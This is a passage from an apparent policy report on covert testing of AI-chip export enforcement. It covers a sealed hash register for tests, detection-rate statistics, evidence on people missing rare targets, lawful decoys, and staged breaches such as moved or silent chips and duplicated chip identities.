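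Immunity should cover whoever carries out the test. Diaz says the Iowa legislature had given the Judicial Branch immunity, so the body that ordered the test was protected but its contractors were not. European testing rules require testers to carry insurance against misconduct and negligence, and don't explicitly grant them immunity. The insurance would pay for damage but wouldn't keep a tester out of jail.

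American law also can't authorise a staged breach in Malaysia or Japan. A chip regulator could copy the European Act's rule for inspecting suppliers' premises outside the EU. Under that rule, the supplier has to consent, and the host country's authority must receive official notice and raise no objection. For a covert test, the notice should go to one or two senior officials who can keep it from their own inspectors, and at least one of them should be able to overrule the local police.

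The easiest way to protect other people's data is to avoid handling it. A test chip should run only the regulator's work, on a machine that no customer shares. If testers come across a customer's files anyway, they should stop without copying anything and tell the control team. European testers must securely delete any passwords and keys they obtain, and their contracts must provide for safe handling of all the data they collect.

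### Stopping a test safely

The most urgent safeguard is a way to stop police from using force. The deputies called people listed on the Iowa letter, but the sheriff testified that he hadn't believed the officials it named were state employees. He changed his mind the next morning, after a court administrator he already knew vouched for them. He had some reason for suspicion, since a burglar could print a letter with an accomplice's phone number.

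The number should therefore belong to an office that police can look up for themselves, such as the regulator's main switchboard, with someone on duty day and night who can reach the control team. It also helps if the control team includes one senior enforcement official who sees every request for a raid or arrest. That official can step in before anyone is in danger, without telling the analysts and inspectors below about the test.

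The control team should write down its reasons for stopping a test before it starts. For a chip test, these might be:

- police or guards are about to use force or arrest someone
- the test is drawing staff away from a real emergency
- an innocent firm is about to face a penalty or bad publicity
- the testers have lost track of a test chip
- the testers have reached systems or data outside the plan.

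The scenario should also include rules for scoring a test that stops early. If the control team steps in because inspectors are on their way to make an arrest, the violation counts as caught. If the team steps in because a chip is lost, the result may be void, and the regulator has to pursue the lost chip as a real case.

Harmless substitutes reduce the damage if a test goes wrong. The regulator's own staff can pose as the barred customer, so no real barred customer gets computing power. If the chip maker can supply a chip that signs replies but can't run AI models, a thief would gain little from stealing it. For test purchases, the regulator can cancel the order before shipment or refuse delivery, as GAO did with the radioactive material it bought in 2022. The control team should list every chip by serial number and account for each one when the test ends.

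The control team should also correct every misleading record that a test leaves behind, including copies that it knows other agencies received. When the charges in Iowa were dropped, Security Boulevard's *Exculpated* (2020) asked who would expunge the testers' arrest records. A staged diversion could likewise leave a false alert in a lawful data centre's file that counts against its next licence application.

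### The sealed test register

When permission for a test is secret, officials may be tempted to lie about it. An official whose friend is caught smuggling could say that it was a test, and an agency that keeps failing its tests could deny that they took place. A bank in Europe can't easily do either, because the authority has approved the test plan in advance. When a chip regulator runs its own tests, no higher body has the plan.

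A sealed test register fills that gap. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Write the entry.** The control team takes the completed scenario, including its time and expected signal, and adds the serial numbers of the test chips and a date for opening the entry.
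2. **Add a random string.** A computer generates 256 random bits, and the team attaches them to the entry.
3. **Compute the fingerprint** of the entry and string together, using a standard function such as SHA-256.
4. **Deposit it.** Before the test starts, the team gives the fingerprint to a custodian outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a court. The custodian numbers and dates it and publishes it. The team keeps the entry and the string secret.
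5. **Run the test.**
6. **Open the entry.** By the date it gives, the team hands the entry and the string to the custodian, who recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches. The team also reports the result.

The random string is needed because the entries alone are easy to guess. An analyst who knew the standard form and the likely chips might narrow a test down to 50 scenarios, 200 sites and 365 dates, or 3.65 million possible entries. An ordinary computer could compute all their fingerprints in seconds and find the match. With the string attached, the analyst would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ values (about 10⁷⁷), which is far too many to try.

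Suppose inspectors find 400 smuggled chips and an official says they were part of a test. The official must then produce an entry that names those chips and matches a fingerprint deposited before the breach. An entry written afterwards won't work, because its fingerprint won't be on the list.

A more careful crook could deposit hundreds of entries in advance for many possible breaches and open only the useful one. The custodian can prevent this by requiring the team to open every entry and by limiting the number of deposits to the approved testing budget. A crook could also register a real smuggling operation as a test beforehand. The register can't detect this because it records only what someone wrote and when, so each test also needs a second signature from outside the agency and a check that the chips came back.

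Opening every entry also stops the agency from dropping its failures. Suppose it registers 20 tests and enforcement catches 8, a detection rate of 40%. If the agency could leave out 7 of the 12 misses, it would report 8 out of 13, or 62%. With the register, everyone can see that it deposited 20 entries and opened only 13. Counting each unopened entry as a miss brings the rate back to 40%, so the agency gains nothing by hiding them. It should still open void tests and give the reason, which must be one of the exclusions it wrote down beforehand.

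The agency could still run unregistered rehearsals and then register only the scenarios that enforcement had caught. The best remedy is to grant immunity only for registered tests. A tester who moved a chip before the fingerprint was deposited would then commit an ordinary export violation, and few contractors would agree to that.

Published deposits could reveal to the people on watch that a test is coming. To avoid this, the control team can deposit the same number of fingerprints every quarter, say 30, using entries that read "no test" to make up the number. It opens these entries on schedule like the rest. Because their text is fixed in advance, the team can't later pass off a failed test as a "no test" entry. The same method could work between rival states if each keeps its own copy of the list.

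## How many tests to run, and how often

An agency with a sealed register has to report every test, but it still has to decide how many to run. If it runs too few, the result could easily be due to luck, but if it runs too many, the people on watch start to expect violations and their performance no longer reflects their ordinary work.

### The margin around a detection rate

Homeland Security's auditors reportedly got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, so the screeners caught 3, or 4.3%. Another 70 attempts of the same kind might easily have produced one catch or six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. The "exact" interval here runs from about 0.9% to about 12%. At the lower rate, screeners would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 3 or more in 70 attempts, and at the upper rate, they would have only a 2.5% chance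 of catching 3 or fewer.

Even by a generous estimate, the screeners were missing almost nine items in ten. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for the auditors' choice of airports and hiding places.

A simpler formula works for large samples if the rate isn't close to 0% or 100%:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of tests. The TSA's Inspection office ran 280 airport tests with one scenario. Their detection rate is classified, but the margin is at most about 6 percentage points, because it is widest at a rate of 50%, where it equals 1.96 × √(0.25 / 280). For 3 catches in 70, the same formula gives a range of −0.5% to 9%. A detection rate can't be negative, so small samples and extreme rates need the exact method.

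The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests. The table shows the exact intervals for a measured rate of 40%.

| Tests | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 64% |
| 40 | 16 | 25% to 57% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

If a regulator measures a 40% detection rate from 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly two-thirds. According to GAO, the Inspection office requires a confidence interval with every detection rate it reports, and a chip regulator should do the same.

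An overall rate that combines several scenarios has a margin too. In the earlier example of four chip breaches, the average weighted by chips at stake was 33%. If the regulator ran 14, 16, 5 and 5 tests of the four breaches, the margin would be

1.96 × √(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …)

or about 13 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the two breaches with the most chips at stake, so further tests should go to those.

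Showing that a rate has changed takes more tests than most people expect. To have an 80% chance of confirming a change from p₁ to p₂, the regulator needs this many tests before the change and the same number after it:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rise from 40% to 60%, that is 95 tests each time.

All of these formulas assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the result of another. Tests at a single site usually aren't. They share a supervisor, equipment and staff, and if the scanner is badly adjusted, every test that day may fail for the same reason. A common correction is

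effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of tests at each site and r is the correlation between results at the same site. Suppose the Inspection office had spread its 280 tests over 28 airports, ten at each, and r was 0.2. The tests would have been worth 280 / 2.8, or 100 independent ones, and the margin would have been 10 points instead of 6. In the extreme case where every test at an airport gives the same result, the 280 tests are worth only 28.

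A chip regulator therefore learns more from one test at each of 40 data centres than from ten at each of four. It also learns more when the tests are spread across several analysts. If one person reads every alert, the regulator learns a lot about that person from 40 tests but little about how a successor would perform.

### A run without misses

Sometimes enforcement catches every planted violation. The measured miss rate is then zero, but the real one may not be. If enforcement misses a share p of violations, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect run is

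upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten tests without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 26%. Twenty such tests lower that limit to 14%, 59 lower it to 5%, and 299 lower it to 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same limits once there are more than about 20 tests. Houston's analysts completed all 901 of their mock cases satisfactorily by the laboratory's own definition, which puts the rate of unsatisfactory work below about 0.33%.

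The formula also applies when enforcement catches none of the planted violations. If it misses 20 out of 20, its detection rate is probably below 14%. If the agency caught nine real violators in the same period, there were probably at least about 65 in total.

A regulator shouldn't require a perfect score. A system that misses only 2% of violations has just a 30% chance of catching all of them in 59 tests. It is better to run more tests and allow a miss, since one miss in 93 tests supports the same 5% limit as none in 59. The regulator has to choose the number of tests beforehand. If it restarted the count after every miss, even a poor system would eventually catch 59 violations in a row.

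### Noticing that enforcement has stopped working

An annual detection rate can hide a failure that began in October. Suppose the analyst who reads location alerts resigns and nobody takes over the inbox. How soon the regulator finds out depends on how often it tests and how many planted violations must go undetected before it investigates.

The chance of exactly k misses in n tests is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

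where p is the share of violations that enforcement misses. Adding up the chances gives the probability that a round of ten tests sets off the alarm.

| Misses that set off the alarm | System misses 5% | System misses 20% | System misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 40.1% | 89.3% | 99.9% |
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 62.4% | 98.9% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 32.2% | 94.5% |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 12.1% | 82.8% |

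An alarm set at three misses nearly always catches a system that has started missing half of all violations, and almost never goes off for a healthy one. With quarterly rounds, a system that misses 5% would set it off about once in 22 years. The alarm is less reliable for smaller declines, as the middle column shows. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 20%, four times as many violations get through, yet a single round has only a one in three chance of setting off the alarm. An alarm set at two misses would go off 62% of the time in that case, but would also produce one false alarm every three years. That seems worthwhile if an investigation takes someone only a week.

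The expected delay is easy to work out. Suppose rounds are T months apart and each has a chance q of exposing the break. The break can begin at any time between two rounds, so on average the next round is T/2 away. It takes 1/q rounds on average to expose the break, so the regulator also has to wait through 1/q − 1 further gaps:

mean delay = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With quarterly rounds, the delay averages 2.25 months when q is 0.8 and 8.5 months when q is 0.3. When q is 0.3, there is also a 24% chance that four rounds pass without exposing the break.

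Small, frequent rounds find a severe breakdown sooner than one big round. A single round of 40 tests a year would almost certainly expose a system that misses half of all violations, but on average six months after the breakdown began. With four rounds of ten, the average delay would be about 1.7 months. The dates should be unpredictable. Choosing a random date within each quarter increases the average wait for the next round from 1.5 months to only 1.75.

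The time each test takes adds to this. In the displaced-chip scenario, enforcement has 60 days to open a case, so the regulator may wait two more months before it can count a miss. It can shorten the wait by checking the earlier steps separately. The verifier should raise an alert within a day, and if it doesn't, the regulator already knows something is wrong.

### Estimating real violations from planted ones

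Software engineers sometimes estimate how many bugs remain in a program by "fault seeding". They insert known bugs, let testers search the program, and see what share of the inserted ones the testers find. The earlier estimate of 90 real violations from nine catches used the same arithmetic:

real violations ≈ real ones caught × planted ÷ planted ones caught

Suppose a regulator plants 20 violations and enforcement catches 15 of them, along with 6 real ones. The detection rate is 75%, so there were probably 8 real violations (6 / 0.75), of which enforcement missed 2.

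The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The exact 95% confidence interval for 15 detections out of 20 runs from 51% to 91%, which implies between about 7 and 12 real violations. Even if the detection rate were exactly 75%, the 6 catches could have come from 6 violations or from 12.

A bigger sample would reduce both problems, but it would not test the method's main assumption, that planted and real violations are equally easy to find. An engineer planting bugs in a hurry will insert simple ones, while the bugs that survive in real programs are often subtle. If enforcement catches 75% of planted violations but only 40% of real ones, the 6 real violations it caught imply a total of 15, of which it missed 9.

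A regulator can test the assumption if it learns of some real violations independently of its own enforcement, such as from a whistleblower or a foreign customs service. Suppose it learns of ten cases this way, and enforcement had already caught four of them. The exact interval for 4 out of 10 is 12% to 74%, which ends just below the 75% for planted cases. This would suggest fairly strongly that the planted cases are too easy to catch, although whistleblowers may also hear about an unusual selection of smugglers.

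The regulator can also compare how enforcement caught planted and real violations. If a location check exposed most of the planted violations within a day, but paperwork exposed most of the real ones months later, the planted ones don't resemble what smugglers are doing.

### Why people miss rare things

Real and planted violations can also differ simply because one kind is more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in artificial images of baggage. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the volunteers' miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In very easy searches, part of the effect occurs because people press the "nothing there" button out of habit. Letting them correct themselves removes that error, but in harder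 searches the effect persists.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They gave the cases fictitious names and histories and spread them over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers revealed that it was a test. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

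Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but the drug-testing laboratories of the 1980s also had good reason to be careful with real samples, and they still did better on samples they knew were tests.

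The wider evidence mostly supports the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from something harmless, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they demand before saying that a target is there. When targets became rare, people's criterion became much stricter, while their sensitivity showed no consistent change. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which suggests that journals favoured striking results. The true shift is therefore probably smaller than the average, though it would be surprising if there were none.

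People may miss rare targets for more than one reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses to mind wandering.

Whether people spot a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, not on how rare targets are overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

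These studies are about finding things in pictures, while an analyst who reads alerts about chips has more time and more records to consult. Still, a stricter criterion is sensible when real cases almost never appear. An analyst who has read 500 location alerts, all caused by network faults, will probably demand a lot of evidence before treating the next one as smuggling.

### False threats on airport X-rays

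Airports plant violations on a far larger scale than any covert test could. They use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags.

1. The screener studies the combined image and presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
2. The system immediately tells the screener whether the threat was a projected one, and records a hit or a miss.
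3. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

A projected threat in airport screening is like a false alert typed into an analyst's queue. It tests whether the screener notices a threat on the screen, but not whether the metal detector works or whether anyone searches bags properly by hand.

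TIP produces enough data to check whether planted and real objects are equally easy to find. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 1.2 million projections, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did well on projections also tended to do well on covert tests. Their odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in TIP score.

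But they found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projections shouldn't be expected to find 90% of actual threats. A small difference in the detection rate can greatly change the estimate of how many threats get through. Suppose screeners catch 79 real items in a year. They missed about 9 if their detection rate was 90%, but 21 if it was 79%.

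One reason for the difference is that some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the image had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or because it showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags. The airport could therefore fix much of the problem by projecting fewer threats onto trays.

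Detection also depended on the difficulty of the test. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues studied, the odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the most complex grade of test as in the simplest. An airport could therefore raise its detection rate considerably just by choosing easier tests.

TIP data also show how many tests it takes to judge one person. Statisticians measure this by reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, as long as the screeners found fewer than 90% of them. Decisions that affect someone's job need at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average, and 0.9 took 481. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when the number of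 tests is multiplied by k:

new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old)

Doubling the tests therefore raises a reliability of 0.7 to 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82.

A chip regulator that runs 40 tests a year and has ten analysts will test each analyst about four times. It can use the 40 results to measure how well the whole system works, but four results per analyst are too few to justify ranking the analysts or punishing one who missed two.

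Even an automated programme can lose its results. GAO found that the TSA's national TIP data were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. After analysing several months of data in 2017, the TSA concluded that TIP helps keep screeners vigilant but isn't much use for designing their training.

### When planting changes the result

The TSA's view that TIP keeps screeners alert fits the laboratory evidence. This alertness helps security but complicates measurement, because frequent planted violations make violations less rare.

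In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this on students searching screens of letters. In one experiment, students looked for two targets, T and O, each of which appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens. The researchers then added 50 planted screens to 150 ordinary ones and counted only the results on the ordinary screens. When all the planted screens contained the same target, students got better at finding that target but not the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted screens contained one target and 20% the other. Detection of the more common target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the less common one rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Eye tracking in a similar experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often.

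A high detection rate for planted violations can be accurate for the kinds that are planted and still mislead about enforcement as a whole. While planting continues, watchers expect those kinds of violation more, so they probably catch more of the real ones too. This effect doesn't extend to kinds that nobody plants, and it may fade if planting stops. If a chip regulator stages only displaced chips, its analysts may become very good at noticing displaced chips and no better at noticing an approved data centre that rents to a barred customer.

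The players in the baggage game show how large the error could be. Suppose enforcement catches 92% of cases of a breach that is often planted, but 27% of cases of one that is rare and never planted. If the regulator catches nine cases of the rare breach and applies the 92% rate, it will estimate that there were about ten cases when there were about 33.

The number of violations a regulator can plant without distorting the test depends on how many real ones there are. Suppose analysts handle 2,000 ordinary alerts a year and 10 of them (0.5%) concern real violations. Adding 40 planted violations raises the share to 2.5%. That is a larger relative increase than the rise from 0.3% to 1% in the mammogram study, which Evans and colleagues thought was too small to matter. Adding the 299 planted violations needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% would raise the share to 13%, with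 about 30 planted violations for every real one. The regulator would then be measuring how analysts perform when violations are far more common than in their ordinary work.

Repeated testing doesn't change how automated checks behave, so a regulator can test them thousands of times. For example, it could send a location verifier many replies from test chips under varied conditions, while letting only a few reach a human analyst. It could also spread the tests of human staff over several years, though the result would then be an average over a period in which the staff and procedures may have changed.

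The regulator could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning analysts to two groups, planting one violation per 500 alerts for the first group and one per 50 for the second, and comparing their detection rates. By the earlier formula, it would need about 77 tests in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the mammogram study. The first group would have to handle 38,500 alerts to see that many tests, so only a large agency, or several agencies working together, could do this.

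Feedback also affects vigilance. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every case increased the shift in their criterion, presumably because nearly every answer confirmed that nothing was there. When Becker and colleagues gave students feedback only on planted cases, which reminded them that targets existed, the students did better. A regulator that wants vigilant analysts should tell them soon about the planted violations they missed. If it wants to measure their ordinary performance, it should wait until the round is over to tell them.

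### Lawful decoys

Analysts can also catch more violations simply by being more suspicious of everyone. Chen and Howe saw something like this when they tested a new way of screening mammograms, with volunteers reading artificial images. They planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. The volunteers found more of the real targets than under the existing system, in which two people read every image, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that the volunteers had become better at telling images with targets from images without them, and advised against a clinical trial.

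To notice this, a regulator needs to know how often analysts wrongly pursue lawful conduct. Ordinary alerts can't give a reliable figure, because nobody knows for certain which are innocent. Buser and colleagues had this problem at the airport. The system counted rejected bags that contained no projected threat, but many of those bags broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids.

The solution is to stage lawful decoys, cases that look suspicious but break no rule. The 50 normal mammograms in the hospital study were decoys of this kind, and some TIP systems can also show complete images of harmless bags. For chips, a regulator could leave a test chip in its licensed data centre and route its replies through a slow network, so that the chip looks further away than it is. The regulator could also install a lawful software update that isn't yet on the approved list. The correct response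 is to investigate and close the case. If an analyst reports a violation instead, that is a false alarm, and the control team has to step in before anyone accuses the data centre.

With both rates, the regulator can separate sensitivity from the criterion:

sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher criterion means people are more reluctant to report a violation. The mammogram study gives these results.

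| Setting | Cancers found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, cancer rare | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, cancer common | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer, as the rarity effect predicts, but they also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The second finding is less certain, because the difference in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance. With 50 decoys, a false alarm rate of 20% has an exact confidence interval of 10% to 34%.

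The false alarm rate also determines how many more lawful operators analysts would wrongly pursue if they were more vigilant. In the earlier example, 10 of the 2,000 alerts were real violations. Analysts who performed like the radiologists in the clinic would catch 7 violations and wrongly pursue 398 lawful operators. If they performed like the radiologists in the laboratory, they would catch 8.8 on average and wrongly pursue 537. Each additional catch would therefore add about 77 false accusations or wasted inspections. That may be worthwhile to catch a shipment of 2,000 chips, but hardly to catch someone reselling five.

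Decoys also keep a test useful when an analyst recognises that a case is staged. If every staged case were a violation, the analyst would then know the right answer, but if half are lawful, the analyst still has to work out whether the case breaks a rule.

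## Staging evasion of attestation and location checks on AI chips

No regulator appears to have run a covert test of chip enforcement, and no published proposal describes one in detail. Engineers have tested parts of the technology openly, and several researchers have called for people to attack it. The covert tests and deadlines below are suggestions. The tests adapt methods used in airports, crime laboratories and banks.

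### What engineers have tried so far

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a location trial on a cloud server with a B200, a recent NVIDIA chip. The trial used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers. The measurements placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The decoys seem to have been false addresses, so nobody moved a chip, and the trial did not test whether an enforcement agency would notice a violation. Even as a test of the measurement alone, rejecting all 11 decoys would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 24%.

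Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more realistic trial, still at the planning stage, that will run for 18 months at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, which builds verification tools, will fit two servers, holding 16 H100 chips in total, with equipment that monitors them while they do real work. The institute's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) writes the test plan, and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. One goal is to detect whether the chips are moved without authorisation. Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

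This separation of builder and tester avoids the problem that airports had when they tested themselves. But the operator has agreed to the attacks, and the tests cover only the equipment, not whether an analyst would believe an alert or an inspector would travel.

Others have asked for similar work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists, as one of the field's open challenges, trying to break verification proposals, perhaps through a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that a verification system needs to be tested to find out what its false alarms typically look like and what causes them.

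The pending US law could give a regulator a reason to run covert tests. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the Chip Security Act for the defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would require the Commerce Department to assess how easily someone could tamper with or disable each security method and what doing so on a large scale would cost, then to update that assessment every year for three years. The clauses don't mention staged violations, but covert tests would supply good evidence for the assessments.

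The March version required Commerce to make companies report failed checks to BIS, but under the June version Commerce's rule only "may include" that duty. If Commerce leaves it out, a licence holder that ignores a failed check breaks no rule, and a test of whether it reports would be unfair. The June text also doesn't direct Commerce to cover chips inside the United States, so a test that depends on the new rules has to use chips abroad.

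### Where test chips come from

A regulator can buy test chips, get them from the maker or borrow them from an operator.

Buying the chips gives the best secrecy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips pass from designers through server builders and a few large distributors to many small resellers. An invented company that buys from one of these resellers leaves the same records as any other customer, and neither the reseller nor the maker knows about the test. The reseller's customer checks might stop the purchase, which would also be a useful result. The drawback is the price. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, ten cost $4 million, just under 1% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. The regulator can reuse or sell the servers.

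The maker can supply chips more cheaply and add special features, such as the ability to sign reports but not run AI models. However, some of its staff would know the serial numbers, and the maker may also run the servers that check locations, as NVIDIA reportedly does. If the regulator ordered 200 chips but only the 20 it used in tests ever caused alerts, anyone with the list of serial numbers could look up the chip behind an alert and tell whether it was a test. The other 180 chips provide cover only if the regulator uses some of them as lawful decoys.

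Chips borrowed from an operator have a real history of ordinary work. The operator's managers know about the loan, so the regulator can use these chips to test the verifier and BIS, but not to test whether that operator reports a violation. Removing the chips needn't attract attention, because data centres already replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year.

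Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS keep a reserve stock of chips to lend to data centres whose own chips are away for inspection. BIS could draw test chips from this stock too, and each loan would add to their record of ordinary use. The registry shouldn't list BIS as the owner of these chips, though, because anyone who can read it would then recognise them.

For most tests, buying seems worth the money. The regulator could save the maker's chips for tests that can't work without the maker's help.

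### Looking ordinary to the checking software

A test chip has to look ordinary to both people and computers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that a chain of certificates links the key that signs a chip's reports to the maker's root certificate. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected parts of a chip that produce attestations.) A test chip's chain should lead to the same root through the same steps as an ordinary chip's. If the maker created a special branch for test chips, the verifier's software would either reject them or show an unfamiliar name. The serial number, firmware version and manufacturing date should also fall within the usual ranges.

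Databases are another likely source of leaks. Programmers often add a field that marks test data to keep it out of the statistics, but everyone with access to the database could then see which chips were tests. The only list of test chips should be in the sealed register, and the control team can correct the statistics after opening it.

A bought chip meets these requirements automatically, but it isn't one of the operator's chips. If the verifier catches 20 of 20 test chips running unapproved software, the verifier's own software evidently compares fingerprints and raises alerts. That doesn't show that operators' chips are sound, because an operator may have altered its chips so that they no longer report truthfully, or may own older ones that can't report at all. To learn about such chips, the regulator has to examine a random sample of operators' chips.

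### Five breaches and their traces

For each of five staged breaches, the table lists the expected signal and the criterion for counting the breach as caught or missed. Deadlines are measured from the day the breach begins.

| Staged breach | Expected signal | Who should see it | Deadline | Caught if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved software | Valid signature, but a fingerprint that isn't on the approved list | Verifier, then BIS analyst | Alert in 1 day, case in 30 | BIS opens a case about the software |
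| Silent chip | No reply to three daily checks in a row | Verifier, then licence holder | Alert in 4 days, answer in 30 | Someone finds out where the chip is, or BIS opens a case because nobody can |
| Duplicate identity | One identity replies from two distant places | Verifier, then BIS analyst | Alert in 1 day, case in 7 | BIS treats the key as copied and looks for both machines |
| Moved chip | A quick reply to the wrong landmark server, or a slow one to the right server | Verifier, licence holder, then BIS analyst | Alert in 1 day, report in 30, case in 60 | BIS opens a case about the chip's location |
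| False report with a valid signature | Nothing at the verifier; another record disagrees | Inspectors, registry staff or licensing officers | Case in 180 days | BIS opens a case and treats the signed report as false |

Unapproved software is the easiest breach to stage. The regulator loads a harmless program that isn't on the approved list, and the chip truthfully reports its fingerprint. As Cankaya points out, a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the checking software. The analyst has to check whether the maker has released an update with that fingerprint, and then ask the operator. The worst response would be to add the unknown fingerprint to the approved list, because this would stop the alerts for every chip that runs the program. The pending US bill is mainly about diversion, so this test suits a licence that also limits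 software.

A tester can stage a silent chip simply by switching one off. Software that only processes incoming reports won't raise an alert when a report fails to arrive, so the verifier needs a list of expected reports and a clock to tell when one is overdue. The same applies to chips that have never reported. Location checks can't find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, so the registry needs a date by which each exported chip should first connect. To test whether the verifier notices a missed date, a tester can buy a chip and leave it in its box.

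Most silent chips will be broken. If a million governed chips failed at the rate in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 12 would go silent for good every day. BIS can't send an inspector after each one, but it could ask the owner to send in the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to ship those chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. BIS could use the same procedure for silent chips, since broken chips can be shipped too. The regulator should also silence whole servers at once. At the same failure rate, a data centre of 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so faults would not explain the loss of 64 in a night. A power cut could, though it would normally end before the chips missed a third check.

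*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies key theft as the main security problem with remote location checks, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make other chips pose as it. To stage the resulting duplicate identity, the maker supplies two test chips with the same identity, and the regulator connects one in Singapore and the other in Frankfurt. Suppose a landmark server in each city gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, and the two checks are ten minutes apart. The cities are about 10,000 kilometres from each other, and no airliner could carry a chip between them in less than ten hours, so the replies must have come from different chips.

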